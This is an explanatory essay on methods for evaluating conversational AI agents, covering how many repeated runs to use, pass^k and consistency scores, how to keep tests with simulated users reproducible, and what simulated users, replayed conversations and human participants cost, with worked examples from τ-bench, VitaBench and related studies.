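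Many teams settle for about four runs. *VitaBench* (2025), a test by the Chinese company Meituan in which simulated customers order food or book travel, justifies this with an experiment. The team ran the test 32 times and checked how close the average of a few runs came to the average of all 32. Averaging four runs gave a mean squared error 77.5% lower than using one run, and the team considered the extra gain from eight runs marginal.

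This figure follows almost exactly from simple arithmetic. The average of k runs drawn from 32 has (32 − k)/(31k) times the squared error of a single run. For four runs, that is a reduction of 77.4%. Because the formula holds for any test, the experiment doesn't show that four runs are enough for VitaBench. Eight runs would cut the remaining squared error by more than half. Whether the extra runs are worth the money depends on how small a difference the evaluator needs to detect.

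### When every run has to succeed

τ-bench uses pass^k, the chance that k runs of a task all succeed. Unlike an average pass rate, pass^k shows whether an agent can repeat a success. If an agent passes a task in six of eight runs, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 for that task is 15/70, or 21%.

An agent's pass^8, the chance that it passes a task in all eight runs, depends on how its failures are spread across tasks. GPT-4o passed about 61% of single runs on the shop tasks. If it had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would be about 2%. If it always passed some tasks and always failed the others, its pass^8 would also be 61%. Its actual pass^8 was about 25%, so it passed some tasks almost every time and many others only occasionally.

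On VitaBench's hardest tasks, which combine several services, OpenAI's o3 passed 30% of runs on average. It passed 61% of the tasks at least once in four runs, but only 6% all four times. The 61% is more useful to someone who can check the result and try again, while the average and pass^k (the share of tasks passed in all k runs) are more useful to a company whose customers get one attempt.

A simulated user's mistakes count against the agent in pass^k, and their effect grows with k. If the simulated user causes 2% of conversations to fail at random, even a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of only 85%. At 5%, it would be 66%. Meituan's team examined 76 failed criteria for one model and traced 7 to the simulated user. The team suggests that repeated runs reduce the problem. More runs make the average steadier, but it will still be too low if the user's mistakes mostly cause failures.

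In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of consistency that doesn't depend on whether the agent succeeds. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always passes or always fails gets 1, and one that passes half the time gets 0. They treat consistency as one part of reliability, along with measures such as how well an agent copes with rephrased instructions. They tested 15 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

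The consistency score needs many runs. With five runs, passes and failures cannot be equal in number, and an agent with a 50% chance of passing has an expected score of 0.2 instead of 0. Evaluators should therefore compare consistency scores only if they come from the same number of runs.

### Keeping an interactive test repeatable

To repeat an interactive test, another team needs the exact versions of the tested model, the simulated user and the judge, because a name like "GPT-4o" can refer to several versions. The team also needs the prompts and settings for all three, the rules for ending a conversation, and the starting state of any database. VitaBench's report gives a dated version of GPT-4.1 for the simulated user but only the name Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the judge.

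Scores also depend on the version of the scenarios. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench's successors to Southeast Asian languages, uses corrected versions of the shop and airline tasks but the original telecoms tasks, because nobody had corrected those. A score on the corrected shop tasks is not comparable with one on the originals, in which Yao and colleagues themselves found faults.

The record should include conversations that the evaluator discarded. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), a language model checks whether the simulated user has told the agent everything it needs, and the team repeats any conversation that fails this check. This avoids penalizing agents for information the simulated user left out. But a conversation may also fail because the agent ended it too early, and repeating it would then remove the agent's mistake from the results. To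 judge how much this matters, readers need to know how many conversations the team repeated for each agent.

Full transcripts are the most valuable part of the record. Another team can use them to look for mistakes by the simulated user, grade the same conversations with a new judge, or run a prefix test. But the team can't recreate the simulated user from transcripts. If the company hosting the model behind it withdraws that model, nobody can test a new model under the same conditions. Seshadri and colleagues considered Claude Sonnet 3.5 for their study because the original τ-bench paper used it, but Anthropic had retired it in October 2025.

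If the model simulating the user becomes unavailable, the evaluator has to replace it, which can change an agent's score by as much as nine points. With some warning, the evaluator can run several tested models with both the old and the new simulated user and measure the change in scores. Subtracting the average change from later scores would make them roughly comparable with earlier ones, but only if the new user affects all the tested models equally. It is safer to rerun the older models with the new user, if they are still available.

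An open model that the evaluator can store avoids this problem because it stays available. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes experiments in which gpt-oss-120b played the user on the team's own computers. A stored model's messages can still vary. Bjarnason and colleagues ran two of the three models they tested locally, and the results for those two varied even at temperature zero.

### What a ten-turn conversation costs

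A language model normally has to process the whole history again before each reply, so the total number of tokens it processes grows faster than the conversation's length. Suppose a conversation has ten user messages of 50 tokens and ten replies of 300 tokens. A prefix test that scores only the last reply needs one call, in which the model processes ten user messages and nine replies, or 3,200 tokens. Under replay, the model processes 50 tokens before its first reply, 400 before its second, 750 before its third and so on, for a total of 16,250.

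A simulated user also has to read the conversation. If the first user message is fixed, the simulated user writes the other nine. With 500 tokens of instructions, it reads 20,250 tokens in total, more than the tested model does. The table assumes a price of $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens for both models, and excludes the cost of the judge.

| Procedure | Model calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
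|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix test | 1 | 3,200 | 300 | $0.009 |
| User-turn replay | 10 | 16,250 | 3,000 | $0.057 |
| Simulated user | 19 | 36,500 | 3,450 | $0.101 |

For 200 scenarios with four runs each, the totals would be about $7, $45 and $80. Doubling the number of turns would roughly quadruple the tokens read under replay, to 67,500. Some providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which would reduce the difference in cost between the procedures.

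The evaluator's other choices can affect cost as much as the source of the user's messages. A prefix test that scores all ten replies, each with its recorded history, costs the same as replay, but its calls can run in parallel. A judge that grades each reply separately, reading the conversation up to that point, would process another 19,250 tokens. If the tested model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply, replay costs about $0.22 and a simulated user adds only a fifth to that. Han and colleagues designed ConvCodeBench partly as a cheaper substitute for live feedback, but the saving is small when the tested model is the main expense.

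AMEMGYM is an extreme case of the simulated user costing less than the tested assistant. Cheng and colleagues report that generating one simulated person's messages costs $0.17 with GPT-4.1 or $0.02 with DeepSeek-V3, while running GPT-4.1 as the tested assistant costs about $13. The simulated user reads only its instructions and the recent conversation, but the assistant processes a history of up to 140,000 tokens and answers ten questions at each of 11 points.

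Cheng and colleagues count only the simulated user, at 17 cents, as the extra cost of live interaction. This is too low, because the tested assistant must also write its side of the conversation, which a replayed history already supplies. The real difference could be much larger, though their figures don't show how much of the $13 pays for the assistant's side.

### Paying people and writing scripts

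People cost far more. ChatBench participants received $5 in basic pay for about 25 minutes, or $12 an hour. Each had nine chatbot conversations, which cost about 56 cents apiece if none of the pay is assigned to the questions they answered alone. Basic pay for all 650 participants came to $3,250.

Dou and colleagues describe human studies as costly, slow and hard to reproduce, and offer simulated users as a practical alternative. These studies cost more when tasks are longer. The 909 human conversations in SimulatorArena lasted more than 20 minutes on average, so at ChatBench's rate each would cost at least $4 and all of them at least $3,600, excluding recruitment fees and the researchers' time. Comparing two models on 385 such conversations each, the number needed to detect a 10-point difference in success, would cost at least $3,000. Simulating all 770 conversations at the price in the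 table would cost about $77.

Evaluators can reuse a recording, so its cost per test falls with every use. Suppose a person's side of a conversation costs $4 to record. A simulated user costs about 4.4 cents more per conversation than replay, so the recording becomes cheaper after about 91 runs, or 23 models with four runs each. A 10-cent recording of a simulated user becomes cheaper on the third run.

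These estimates hold only if the recording stays useful. Designers have to replace recordings when the conversations become too easy for new models or when the test items leak into training data. Someone also has to check whether the recorded messages still fit each new model's replies. At $12 an hour, five minutes of reading costs $1, about ten times as much as the whole simulated conversation. Simulated users need checking too, so evaluators will probably read only a sample of the conversations with either method.

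An interactive test also has one-off costs. Cheng and colleagues spent about $0.40 per simulated person to generate the facts, questions and prepared messages with GPT-4.1. Careful human work takes much longer. Yao and colleagues ran each of τ-bench's 115 shop tasks more than 40 times to look for faults, which is over 4,600 conversations. At 10 cents each, the computing would cost about $460, so the main expense was probably the time people spent reading them and rewriting the instructions.

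Public results rarely make these costs easy to compare. The *TAU-bench Retail* leaderboard, hosted at Princeton, is an exception because it lists the total cost of running each agent next to its accuracy. For agents with several runs, it also gives the lowest and highest values, labeled as confidence intervals. That label is misleading because this range tends to widen as runs are added, while a confidence interval for the average gets narrower.
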